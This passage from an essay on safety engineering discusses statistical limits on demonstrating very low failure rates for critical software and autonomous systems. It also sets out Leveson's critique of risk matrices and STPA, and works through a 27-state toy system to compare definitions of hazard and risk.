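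According to Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), software must run for 30 million hours without failure to support a failure rate below one in ten million per hour at 95% confidence. By the same formula, a rate below one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours, which is about 342,000 years for a single unit, or 342 years for a thousand units running day and night. Software that controls an aircraft can have targets in this range, and two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing could not establish them.

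Even this bound holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin requires that the chance of failure stay constant over time, whatever has happened before, that the records include every failure, and that past and future inputs have the same distribution. He also requires great confidence that no unnoticed feature of the surroundings affected the results.

Two of his examples show how easily the conditions fail. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its critical function, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maker's operating records usually leave this mode out, so a customer who occasionally enters that combination could see the software fail despite an impressive record. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS in any way, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors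 switched on a GPS jammer. In both cases the record did not cover a reachable state of the environment, and more hours of operation without that state would not have helped.

For some systems the conditions are realistic. A nuclear protection system can start from the same initial state each time, respond to a short series of measurements, and then reset. A general-purpose operating system carries over far too much from one moment to the next, and Ladkin thinks that establishing its reliability in this way is close to infeasible. Yet an annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, describes the approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems. (The annex is guidance and does not bind anyone, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.)

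### Starting from what the assessor already believes

A 95% confidence level measures only how rarely a worse system would produce such a good record. Ladkin explains it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, and many engineers read it that way. To get a probability for the rate itself, an assessor has to start with a prior, which states how probable the different rates were before the test.

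Priors are easy to abuse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a cautious alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, to automated cars. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

For example, suppose the design and its verification make an assessor 90% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% just above the rate the assessor wants to claim. After a million failure-free hours, the assessor can be at least 96% confident that the rate is no more than one in a million per hour. With the 3/*n* bound alone, the assessor would have needed 3 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident.

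But the assessor's confidence in the original figure, one in a billion, remains at 90% however long the test lasts, because no test can distinguish that rate from one only slightly higher. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), warns that for extreme targets the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs.

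The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override an automated car's planned move. Their illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors using such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative.

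Salako and Muhammad also describe why it is hard to record every failure. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, this does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, usually with a simulation that might be wrong. Salako and Muhammad leave errors of this kind out of their model.

### Testing where failures are likely

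Another way to save effort, called importance sampling, is to test more often in the conditions most likely to cause failures and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a system always fails in certain conditions, which make up one operating hour in a thousand, and never fails otherwise. A tester could create those conditions in half of all tests and count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate would still be one in a thousand, but the tester would see failures in half the tests.

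Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine importance sampling with a guaranteed upper bound. They begin with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe. An algorithm then learns where in this set a more detailed simulator produces failures, and draws extra tests from that region. The remaining tests come from the original distribution of conditions, which limits the weight any one failure can have.

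In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a band of heights. After a million runs, the method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the probability of failure, compared with 0.0143 for ordinary random testing. A separate estimate from 100 million runs put the true value at about 0.0137, so the new bound was much tighter, even though the learned region did not contain all the failures. In the other experiment, a car following another car had a failure probability of about 0.00845. In the simplified model, the car could brake at 8 m/s², but in the tests it could brake at only 3 m/s².

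These probabilities are all around one in a hundred, far above one in a billion. The bound that Dietrich and colleagues prove also includes a term that, at 95% confidence, is at least 8.6/*N* for *N* runs, so certifying one in a billion would take more than 8 billion simulated runs, even if none of them failed. The method is good at measuring failures that it can find, but it doesn't avoid the 3/*n* problem.

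A computer can complete simulated runs much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours, so 8 billion runs may sometimes be feasible. The result would then depend on whether the simulator represents the real system well enough and whether the assumed distribution of operating conditions is appropriate. DNV, the certification company that co-authored the paper, gives these conditions in its account of the method, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

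He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue for building safety cases around guarantees of this sort. They contrast two goals for machines such as automated cars and household robots. The first is to prove that the machine is safe in every scenario its environment could produce, which amounts to proving that no failure is reachable. The second is to prove that the average failure rate, with scenarios weighted by their probability, is below a threshold. They consider the first goal impractical for complex machines in complex surroundings and recommend the second. They would still use formal proof for the scenarios it can handle, and use statistics only for the rest.

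Their proposal is useful partly because it lists what the threshold has to cover: the failure rate measured in tests, plus possible errors from testing only a finite sample, from differences between the machine's behaviour in tests and in use, and from misjudging the probabilities of the scenarios. The last error seems the hardest to control. With a threshold of one in a billion, a proof would fail if the assessor had underestimated the probability of some fatal kind of storm by one in a million, which would be very hard to notice. They describe ways in which future research might bound these errors, but they don't yet have a proof of this kind for a complex machine.

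### Leveson's case against likelihood ratings

Most hazard analyses don't attempt any of this. Instead, analysts rate an event's severity and likelihood, then look up the level of risk in a table called a risk matrix. In one version from a US military standard, a "catastrophic" but "improbable" event is a medium risk.

Leveson (2019) argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that the likelihood side of the risk matrix is mostly guesswork. She considers likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy" because engineers usually build a new system to do something the old one couldn't, and because the system's use and environment change afterwards. Failure records exist mainly for standard hardware components, so analysts concentrate on those and neglect software, operators and management.

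Analysts also tend to rate failures one at a time. Suppose that each of two instruments fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both instruments fail on one flight in a million. But if half of each instrument's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail on about one flight in 2,000, and an analyst who rates each instrument separately will miss this. Leveson adds that analysts often assume the crew will recognise a failure and respond correctly, although accident investigators frequently blame the crew for not doing so.

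Her main evidence comes from projects that applied STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), a method she developed. An analyst using STPA starts from control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, such as a pilot not applying enough pedal, and looks for scenarios that could lead to those actions, including ones in which every component works as specified.

For an upgrade of the Black Hawk helicopter, the official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing redundant hardware and a rigorous software process. Leveson objects that redundancy protects against parts wearing out but not against design errors, and that rigorous programming does not fix wrong requirements, which she says cause almost all accidents involving software. STPA found what she calls realistic and relatively likely routes to every failure that the official assessment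 had dismissed as improbable. She also notes that a loss of communication had already contributed to a 1994 accident in which American fighters mistakenly shot down Black Hawks.

The other project concerned the software-intensive positioning system of a new naval vessel that Leveson does not name. The vessel entered service on the basis of the official risk assessment, and its operators ignored the STPA results. Within two months, it collided with a nuclear submarine and suffered extensive damage. Leveson writes that the cause "sounds like" a scenario STPA had identified.

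Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and she is using it to defend her own method. A realistic route to a failure shows that the failure is reachable, but gives little indication of how often it will occur. When she calls the Black Hawk routes "relatively likely", she is judging likelihood with no more data than the analysts she criticises. In the vessel case, STPA can produce a long list of scenarios, and finding something similar to the eventual accident is less impressive in a long list than in a short one. She doesn't say how long the list was, or what likelihood the official assessment gave to a collision.

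Even so, the Black Hawk case shows a real error. The official estimate left out whole classes of paths, so it was too low and did not justify the label "improbable". This is clear even without knowing the probability of the missing paths. The vessel's case is weaker, although the STPA study came before the collision, so at least nobody constructed the scenario to fit the accident.

Better ratings would not fix every problem with the matrix. Frequent weather events are often mild and rare ones severe. Leveson cites work by Anthony Cox which found that when events tend to follow this pattern, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

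### Ranking controls instead

Leveson would keep the matrix but replace guesses about likelihood with the strength of the available controls. In her simplest version, each possible cause of a hazard gets one of four ranks, from strongest to weakest:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. The design can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The design or operating procedures can detect the cause and limit its effects.
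4. Only training and procedures are available.

Analysts can assign these ranks early in a project, before there is a detailed design or any failure data. Leveson did something similar for NASA, where engineers were comparing hundreds of possible architectures for crewed space exploration. No comparable missions existed, so experts rated the difficulty, cost and effectiveness of mitigating each hazard, and a program combined these ratings with the hazard's severity.

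Leveson acknowledges that the scheme assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She thinks this is a better assumption than applying old hardware failure rates to a new system or making up numbers for everything else. That seems right, but the ranks describe the designers' response and leave out how often the environment makes it necessary. Crews usually deal with storms by detecting them on radar and turning away. This response is rank 3 both over a desert with one storm a year and over a tropical coast with one every afternoon. An airline deciding where to spend money on better radar also needs to know how often storms occur in each place.

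### What defenders of probability reply

Leveson's objections were not new, and the best answer to them predates her article. In 1990, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London argued that nobody could demonstrate extremely low failure rates for complex software. Their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), reports that some practitioners they respect are "dead set against" probabilities for design faults, and consider such probabilities a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion.

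They agree with these critics about much of the evidence. Like Leveson, they deny that good development practice shows that a system has achieved a particular failure rate. They say it is, at most, evidence that the software may contain no faults. They also complain that targets have become more demanding without matching progress in testing. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while the limit for a newer reactor design was once in a billion.

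But Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers should keep using probability, but more carefully. The uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Experts who disagree about whether to use STPA or another method can settle the matter only by arguing about which leads to fewer accidents, which is an argument about frequencies. Littlewood and Strigini also want assessors to state how confident they are in each claim. Sometimes this will show that there is little reason for confidence before a system enters service, which they call "a benefit, not a defect". A regulator can then refuse permission or openly accept a weaker target, in which case everyone can see that the decision is political.

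Littlewood and Strigini also argue that how low a failure probability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. A few lines of code in a nuclear protection system allow stronger claims than the huge network of computers behind air traffic control. Some readers had taken their earlier paper to say that nobody could support a claim of a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they deny that there is a fixed limit.

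In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leveson's criticisms are strong against a bare rating such as "improbable", which gives no period, confidence level or list of the paths considered. They are much weaker against a claim like "at most one in 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence, if future conditions resemble past ones", because a reader can check each part of it. But no statistical method can account for a path that nobody has thought of and no test has covered. STPA is designed to find such paths, so an assessor could sensibly use it before estimating likelihood.

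### Likelihoods after something unlikely

People also seem to be bad at judging likelihood. Leveson draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to argue that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a cause for it. If no cause comes to mind, they conclude that the event is very unlikely or impossible. They also tend to stop looking once they find one explanation.

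Ladkin describes a related problem in accident investigation. Accidents are unlikely, and he thinks people have poor intuitions about "likelihoods conditional on unlikelihood". Suppose an accident has only two possible causes, one with a probability of one in 100 million per flight and the other one in a billion. Both are extremely unlikely before the accident, but once it has happened, the first has a probability of about 91% and the second about 9%. An investigator would therefore be wrong to dismiss the first cause because "that practically never happens", even though this is true of ordinary flights.

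Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters here, and intuition is little help in telling one in 100 million from one in a billion. Ladkin wants investigators to list the possibilities first, as he did for the Air India accident, and judge their likelihoods later. As investigators establish more facts, the possibilities usually narrow to a few coherent scenarios, and it becomes much easier to judge how likely a particular event is within each.

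The same difficulty arises before any accident has happened, whenever an analyst has to estimate the probability of a late step on a rare path. It is hard to estimate how often a severe storm will lie across an airliner's route, and harder to estimate how often the crew will turn the wrong way when the storm is there and the radar has failed, because hardly anyone has seen that happen.

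## Definitions of hazard, tested on a system with twenty-seven states

An analyst has to decide whether a condition is a hazard before estimating its likelihood or ranking its controls. Engineers can choose from several definitions of hazard. These give the same answer for obvious cases such as an engine fire, but different answers for routine flight and for a toy system from 1998 that is small enough to calculate every probability by hand.

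### Six definitions

Leveson (1995), as quoted by Ladkin (1998), defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions of a system that, together with other conditions in its environment, "will lead inevitably to an accident". She offered this as her best reading of how engineers use the word. The accident only has to be inevitable once the environmental conditions hold. For example, an aircraft below 28,000 feet over the Himalayas is in a hazard state because, in some places and on some headings, it cannot avoid the ground.

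In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson dropped "inevitably" and wrote "worst-case environmental conditions" instead. Leveson and Thomas (2018) kept that wording in their handbook on STPA. One of their examples is a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control whether radioactive material escapes but not which way the wind blows. The escape is therefore the hazard, and wind towards a city is part of the worst case. Analysts using this definition have to imagine the least favourable surroundings, but it sets no limit on how unfavourable those can be.

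The variation recorded in *Definitions and Terminology* requires the environmental state to be reachable. A mountain at 35,000 feet isn't reachable, so it does not make the cruise a hazard. Ladkin adds that the same wording can be reversed to define environmental hazards. A thunderstorm is then a hazard because an aircraft could plausibly be inside it.

The reversed version is closer to everyday speech. *Engineering a Safer World* observes that people in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard, while in system safety the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain. Ladkin's 1998 article gives the example of a child running into the road after a football. Most drivers would call the child a hazard, but if the car is moving at 0.001 km/h the child is in no danger, and at 50 km/h the situation is serious. Ladkin considers the choice of name unimportant because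 analysts have to study both the system states and the environmental states that contribute to accidents.

MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for system safety. The wording that Ladkin discussed defines a hazard as a condition that is prerequisite to a mishap, the military term for an accident. Such a condition is necessary for an accident, whereas Leveson's definitions and the reachable-state variation are about what is sufficient for one. The later edition, MIL-STD-882E, instead defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that "could lead to" a mishap.

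Many definitions of hazard are based on what could happen. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and notes that this definition is broad. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) gives an unusually explicit version for a function that lets an automated car swerve when braking alone may not prevent a crash. It defines a state as hazardous if something in it could do harm and there is a "nonzero likelihood" that a loss will follow.

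Ladkin's own definition, the one his textbook actually adopts, is that a hazard substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. Here are all six, with the two versions of Leveson's wording listed separately:

| Definition | What connects the hazard to an accident | Which environment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson, 1995 | the accident is inevitable | any that supplies the "other conditions" |
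| Leveson and Thomas | a loss will follow | the worst case |
| Reachable-state variation | the two are a sufficient cause | any reachable state |
| MIL-STD-882, as Ladkin discussed it | the accident requires the hazard | not specified |
| Arab and colleagues | the likelihood of loss is above zero | whatever might occur |
| Ladkin's textbook | the hazard substantially raises risk | whatever might occur, weighted by probability |

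Some engineers doubt that such precision is possible. In 1998, John McDermid told a safety mailing list that nobody could define such concepts precisely. Ladkin replied that using the word "hazard" would then be an art, and people learning it would need written guidelines. He asked why those guidelines could not serve as a definition. The question is a good one, but guidelines can consist of examples and advice that don't reduce to one sentence. His stronger point is that McDermid had no proof of impossibility, while engineers plainly benefit from methods they can explain to each other.

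### How routine flight becomes a hazard

Ladkin's objection to the reachable-state variation is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. A hazard is a condition of the system that some reachable state of the environment would make sufficient for an accident.
2. A storm strong enough to destroy an airliner is a reachable state of the environment on a routine flight.
3. Flying into such a storm is sufficient for an accident.
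4. Therefore, routine flight is a hazard.

Whether the premise about reachability holds depends on the period considered. A violent storm may not be reachable within the next few minutes of one flight, but hazard lists usually cover an aircraft type or an airline over years of operation. Over that period the premise is hard to deny, because storms of this strength do occur on air routes and the variation does not require them to be likely.

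The premise about sufficiency is true almost by definition, because "strong enough" means strong enough to destroy the aircraft. But the premise is about flying *into* the storm, while the conclusion is about a routine flight with a storm somewhere on its route. Crews on routine flights watch their radar and turn away. If "routine flight" includes this behaviour, a visible storm 100 km ahead isn't sufficient for an accident.

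Choosing a worse storm would repair the argument. The Dallas–Fort Worth storm grew from Level 2 to Level 4 in a few minutes, which Ladkin describes as among the fastest changes anyone had observed. A storm that developed around an aircraft faster than its crew could respond would be sufficient even with a careful crew. Such storms must be much rarer than ordinary severe ones, but the variation contains no probability, so the conclusion follows as long as they can plausibly occur.

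Requiring that the system's condition contribute to the accident would tighten the definition of hazard, but flight would still count as one. Under the counterfactual test in Ladkin's textbook, a phenomenon passes if the accident would not have happened without it. This test removes irrelevant conditions, such as the colour of the seats. Flight passes because an aircraft on the ground would not have broken up in a storm at 35,000 feet.

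Under the variation, parking is also a hazard, because a tornado strong enough to wreck a parked aircraft is reachable at many airports. If both flying and not flying are hazards, the word no longer distinguishes danger from normal operation.

Hazard lists would be much less useful if we accepted this conclusion and said that aircraft are always in a hazardous condition, although doing so involves no contradiction. Ladkin wrote in 1998 that the point of identifying hazard states is to distinguish states that need extra attention from those that don't. *Engineering a Safer World* rejects "can lead to an accident" as a definition for a similar reason. Nearly every state of a system fits it, including every moment an aircraft spends in the air, and the designer of an air traffic control system cannot reasonably keep aircraft on the ground.

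Most of the other definitions have the same problem. The worst-case wording covers every storm that the variation does, and Leveson and Thomas concede that an aircraft in flight could "arguably" meet it, so they add a separate rule to keep such states off the list. Under the prerequisite definition, being airborne is a hazard even without a storm, because every midair collision requires it. Every flight also meets the definition that requires only a nonzero likelihood of loss.

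The 1995 definition is less straightforward. Ladkin argued in 1998 that it does not make an ordinary takeoff a hazard for flying into terrain, because several further changes to the system, such as a turn towards a mountain at too low an altitude, must follow before a collision becomes inevitable. Takeoff is a hazard only if the aircraft cannot climb steeply enough to clear the obstacles around the airport. This reasoning relies on mountains staying where they are, so it fails for storms, which can form or move while the aircraft continues as before.

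### The system

Ladkin's toy system allows a more exact comparison. It has three objects, *x*, *y* and *z*, each in condition 1, 2 or 3, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint states, written as three digits in the order *x*, *y*, *z*. An object can move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but never back. Only one object moves at a time, and every possible move is equally likely. From 112, for example, the next state is 212, 122 or 113, each with probability 1/3. From 113, it is 213 or 123, each with probability 1/2, because *z* is already in condition 3 and can't move.

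The system consists of *x* and *y*, and *z* is its environment. The system starts in 11, and *z* is equally likely to start in 1, 2 or 3. The goal is for the system to reach 13. The only loss is the joint state 123, which counts as one unit of harm, so risk is the probability of reaching 123.

Ladkin gives the objects no meaning, but they could represent a crew's outdoor job. The condition of *y* shows whether the job is waiting to start, under way or finished, and *z* is the weather, which can worsen from calm to windy to stormy. If *x* moves, the crew has called off the job, and neither success nor loss is possible. The loss is a storm while the job is under way. The crew makes every decision at random, which a real crew would not do.

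The chance of loss from each joint state is easiest to find by working backward.

- From 122, one of three moves leads to the loss, so the chance is 1/3.
- From 121, one of three moves leads to 122 and the other two to safety, so the chance is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- From 113, one of two moves leads to the loss, so the chance is 1/2.
- From 112, the three moves lead to chances of 0, 1/3 and 1/2. Their average is 5/18.
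- From 111, the three moves lead to chances of 0, 1/9 and 5/18. Their average is 7/54.

A loss can no longer happen from the other 21 states, apart from 123 itself. Since the three starting states are equally likely, the overall risk is the average of 7/54, 5/18 and 1/2, which is 49/162, or about 30%. The system also rarely succeeds. It reaches the goal without a loss in 8/81 of runs, or about 10%, and aborts the task in the remaining 60% or so.

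### Which state is the hazard

Ladkin concludes that, under Leveson's 1995 definition, the system's only hazard state is 12, in which the job is under way. If the system stays in state 12 while the weather worsens from windy to stormy, the loss occurs without the system doing anything more.

The starting state, 11, is not a hazard, because the loss is not inevitable even in the worst environmental condition, 3. The system has to move to state 12 before the loss can occur, and it might cancel the job instead.

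This verdict depends on reading "conditions in the environment" to include changes as well as fixed states. If only fixed states counted, the system would have no hazard states. With *z* fixed in 3 while the system is in 12, the loss has already happened, and a hazard is supposed to come before the loss. With *z* fixed in 1 or 2, the loss never happens. Ladkin defends the broader reading with the storm levels used in aviation, each of which is one lasting condition even as the storm changes within it.

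The reachable-state variation gives the same result here as the 1995 definition, because *z* can always get to 3. If somebody locked *z* in condition 1, the worsening weather that makes 12 a hazard could not occur, so 12 would not be a hazard under the variation. It would still be one under the 1995 definition if "other conditions" included conditions that cannot occur.

There are three ways to enter the hazard state before a loss:

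- Start in 111 and move to 121. The probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- Start in 112 and move to 122. The probability is again 1/9.
- Start in 111 and move to 112, then to 122. The probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27.

These add up to 7/27, or about 26%. The path from 111 through 121 to 122 adds nothing, because the system has already entered the hazard state at 121.

Three paths lead through the hazard state to the loss. Two start in 111 and take three moves, one through 121 and the other through 112. Each has probability 1/81. The third starts in 112, takes two moves, and has probability 1/27. Their probabilities add up to 5/81, or about 6%.

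But a loss can also occur directly from 113, which means starting the job in a storm. Starting in 113 and making the wrong move has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The path from 112 through 113 adds 1/18, and the path from 111 through 112 and 113 adds 1/54. The sum is 13/54, or about 24%. Adding this to 5/81 gives 49/162, which matches the figure found by working backward.

### Hazard level and danger

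In the framework Ladkin was examining, engineers assess risk by combining the "hazard level" (the hazard's likelihood and severity), the "danger" (Leveson's term for the likelihood that the hazard leads to an accident) and the hazard's duration, rather than calculating risk path by path. These components have stayed in use. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) lists them as the usual way of assessing risk in systems engineering, and *What is System Safety?* divides risk analysis into the likelihood of a hazard and the likelihood that it results in an accident.

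In the toy system, duration plays no part and severity is one, so the hazard level is 7/27. Combining this with the danger should give 5/81, the risk that comes through the hazard state. Ladkin argues that no sensible operation will do this. With addition, the danger would have to be negative. With subtraction, it would be 16/81 (Ladkin mistakenly gives 16/27), a positive number with no clear meaning. With multiplication, it would be 5/21, which he also rejects because every probability in the system comes from halves and thirds. The denominator of such a probability can have no prime factors other than two and three, but 21 is divisible by seven.

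This argument is mistaken. The rule about denominators holds for the probability of following a path, but the danger is a conditional probability, the chance of a loss *given* that the system has entered the hazard state. A conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities, so its denominator can have factors that theirs lack. For example, each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, but given that the result is not a six, the probability of a one is 1/5, and 5 is not a factor of 6.

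The danger can be calculated directly. Of the 7/27 chance of entering the hazard state, 3/27 is by way of 121 and 4/27 by way of 122. Once the system has entered, the chance that it did so at 121 is therefore 3/7, and the chance that it did so at 122 is 4/7. The chance of a loss is 1/9 from 121 and 1/3 from 122, so the danger is

3/7 × 1/9 + 4/7 × 1/3 = 5/21

and

7/27 × 5/21 = 5/81

Multiplying the probability of the hazard by the probability of a loss given the hazard gives exactly the right answer. This holds in any system, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Ladkin observes that the correct risk comes from combining the probability of each joint state that contains the hazard with that state's chance of a loss, which is the same calculation without averaging over the joint states.

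His objection is still partly right, because the danger of the hazard state depends on the state of the environment when the system enters it. If *z* always starts in 1, the system usually enters at 121, and the danger falls to 1/6. If *z* always starts in 2, the system can enter only at 122, and the danger rises to 1/3.

| *z* starts in | Chance of entering 12 before a loss | Danger | Loss through 12 | Loss through 113 | Total risk |
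|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | 1/6 | 2/27 | 1/18 | 7/54 (13%) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 5/18 (28%) |
| 3 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance | 7/27 | 5/21 | 5/81 | 13/54 | 49/162 (30%) |

Suppose an engineer measures the danger in an environment where *z* always starts in 1, and the hazard level in one where it always starts in 2. Multiplying the two gives 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, which is half the actual risk of 1/9 through the hazard state in the second environment. A real engineer could make the same mistake by using one airline's records to estimate the chance that an engine failure leads to a crash at another airline that flies over mountains.

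Ladkin's later textbook treats the engineering notions of risk more gently, describing them as ways to approximate the expected value of harm that are close or exact under strong, often unrealistic independence assumptions. In the toy system, the multiplication doesn't require independence, but both figures must describe the same mixture of environments, and the result covers only accidents that pass through the hazard state.

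### Accidents without a hazard state

In the toy system, 39 of every 49 losses, or about 80%, pass through state 113, and in none of them was the system in a hazard state beforehand. The correction about multiplication doesn't affect this other result of Ladkin's. He concludes that any definition of risk through hazards alone is "seriously misleading".

In the last table, as the environment's starting condition gets worse, the chance of entering the hazard state falls from 4/9 to zero, while the risk almost quadruples. A manager who judged safety by how often the crew was in a hazard state would report the best results for the worst starting condition, where half of all runs end in a loss.

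*What is System Safety?* leaves analysts some freedom in choosing the precursors of an accident but requires at least one for every possible accident. A hazard list containing only the state 12 would also fail this test, because the loss through 113 would have no precursor on the list.

Ladkin considers several ways to fix the definitions. Allowing more than one object to move at a time makes the problem worse, because the system could then jump from 111 straight to 123. Calling the loss state itself a hazard would cover every accident, but finding the chance of entering that hazard would then mean calculating the chance of a loss directly, and the concept of a hazard was supposed to help with that calculation.

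One could also insist that "risk" simply means whatever the definition produces, here 5/81. Ladkin answers with a bet. Someone who believed that figure would consider odds of about 15 to 1 against a loss fair. Over 162 runs, they could expect to collect one unit on each of 113 runs and pay out about 15 units on each of the other 49, leaving them roughly 630 units poorer. Risk figures are meant to guide decisions like this one, so a definition that leads people to accept a losing bet is a poor one.

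He also considers replacing inevitability with a threshold, defining a hazard as a system state that, in worst-case conditions, raises the likelihood of an accident to an unacceptable level. If the threshold is below 13/54, the risk through 113, the starting state is a hazard, and so is every other state from which an accident is possible. If it is above 13/54, the starting state is not a hazard, and the loss through 113 still happens without a hazard.

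The figure of 13/54 is an average over the environment's starting conditions, but the definition uses the worst case. With *z* in its worst condition short of a loss, the likelihood of a loss is 1/2 from the starting state and 1/3 from state 12. Under a threshold of 40%, waiting to start would therefore be a hazard, but having the job under way would not. If the worst case also includes the environment's next move, a loss from state 12 is certain, and a threshold between 1/2 and 1 makes state 12 the only hazard. Ladkin's conclusion holds on either reading, because no threshold covers both kinds of accident without including the starting state.

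Just before the loss through 113, the system is in state 11, which is also where every run begins. Any definition based only on system states must therefore either count the starting state as a hazard or miss this accident. Because 113 and 111 differ only in the weather, a definition must include the environment to distinguish them. *Engineering a Safer World* allows this, since its hazards can lie in the system's relationship to an object in its environment.

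Ladkin argues that engineers have to separate two situations, whatever they call them. In the first, the environment could complete the accident by itself, and the best engineers can do is keep the system out of that state. In the second, the system is merely likely to enter such a state, and they can change the design so that it does not. They would still need this distinction if real systems were complicated enough to make the weaker definition reasonable, as defenders of the threshold might say.

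### How the other definitions sort the states

The table below gives the results for the five joint states from which a loss can still occur. In the "prerequisite" column, the loss from 113 and the loss from 122 count as two different accidents, as they do in Ladkin.

| Joint state | Chance of loss | Hazard under Leveson, 1995 | Hazard as a prerequisite | Hazard by nonzero likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
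| 111 | 7/54 (13%) | no | no | yes |
| 112 | 5/18 (28%) | no | no | yes |
| 113 | 1/2 (50%) | no | yes | yes |
| 121 | 1/9 (11%) | yes | no | yes |
| 122 | 1/3 (33%) | yes | yes | yes |

The 1995 definition includes the state with the lowest chance of a loss and leaves out the one with the highest.

The prerequisite definition does better on these figures, because it picks out the two riskiest states. It excludes state 121 because the loss from 122 can also happen through 112. (Ladkin's text at one point calls 112 the immediate precondition of an accident, but he must mean 113.) But the definition's success depends on how finely the analyst divides up accidents. If "a loss" counts as a single type of accident, neither 113 nor 122 is a prerequisite, since each can occur without the other. And if the analyst uses system states instead of joint states, 11 is a prerequisite of every accident,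 because every run starts there.

Ladkin also objects that if one state is a prerequisite of a second, and the second is a prerequisite of an accident, both are hazards. An analyst who adds up the expected loss from each hazard then counts the same accident twice. Counting only the last state before each accident avoids this, but then listing hazards has no advantage over listing accidents.

Arab and colleagues' nonzero standard makes all five states hazardous, including two of the possible starting states that have *z* below its worst condition, so switching the system on is a hazard. This verdict depends only on whether a loss is possible. It may seem right here, where the risk is 30%, but it would be the same if each dangerous move had a one-in-a-million chance. Arab and colleagues also recommend adding a state's predecessors to the hazardous set whenever the risk of harm increases. Repeating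 this from 123 adds 122 and 113, then 121 and 112, and finally 111, at which point the set contains every state from which a loss can still occur.

Gleirscher, who models risk for autonomous robots, treats risk as the possibility of undesired states that a process can reach and cannot entirely avoid. For simplicity, he leaves out probabilities. An analyst can start by marking states as dangerous, or can start with no states marked as safe and add safe ones one at a time. Gleirscher prefers marking dangerous states because the other approach treats the whole state space as unsafe at first, which can be too restrictive. This happens in the toy system, which has 21 provably safe states but cannot start in any of them, so a rule that permitted only those states would keep it switched off forever.

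Arab and colleagues avoid that result by adding a separate risk threshold, which helps to decide when the car needs an evasive manoeuvre. They also distinguish irreversible losses, such as injuries, from reversible ones, such as minor traffic violations. In the toy system, a threshold of 30% would select states 113 and 122, and one of 40% only 113. The threshold therefore makes the distinction that people usually expect the word "hazard" to make. This works for a car that has to decide within a fraction of a second, if it can estimate the risk well enough. It doesn't help an analyst who is still listing hazards and has no probabilities yet.

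Ladkin's own definition also depends on probabilities, and it gives a surprising result for state 12. In calm weather, starting the job slightly lowers the risk, from 7/54 in state 111 to 6/54 in 121, because a crew that has started may finish before a storm arrives, while one still waiting may start during it. In windy weather, starting the job raises the risk from 5/18 to 1/3, an increase of a fifth. Whether that is "substantial" is a matter of judgement. A storm arriving before the crew has started is a clearer case, as it raises the risk from 5/18 to 1/2.

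Under Ladkin's definition, a hazard can be a phenomenon of the system, its environment or both, so state 113 can count as one. This removes the gap he found in Leveson's definition. But "raises" requires a comparison, and Ladkin does not specify the baseline in his entry on hazard. Compared with leaving the system off, which carries no risk, switching it on raises the risk to 30%, so starting up is again a hazard. Routine flight is ambiguous in the same way, because a passenger's chance of dying in an air accident is tiny but still much higher on a flight than at home.

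In a neighbouring entry in the same chapter, Ladkin calls a failure dangerous if continuing to operate with it is substantially riskier than continuing without it would have been. This suggests using ordinary operation as the baseline for hazards too. Cruising towards a storm with a broken radar would then be a hazard, and routine cruise would not. The analyst would still have to decide what counts as ordinary operation.

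## Ways to separate intended operation from danger

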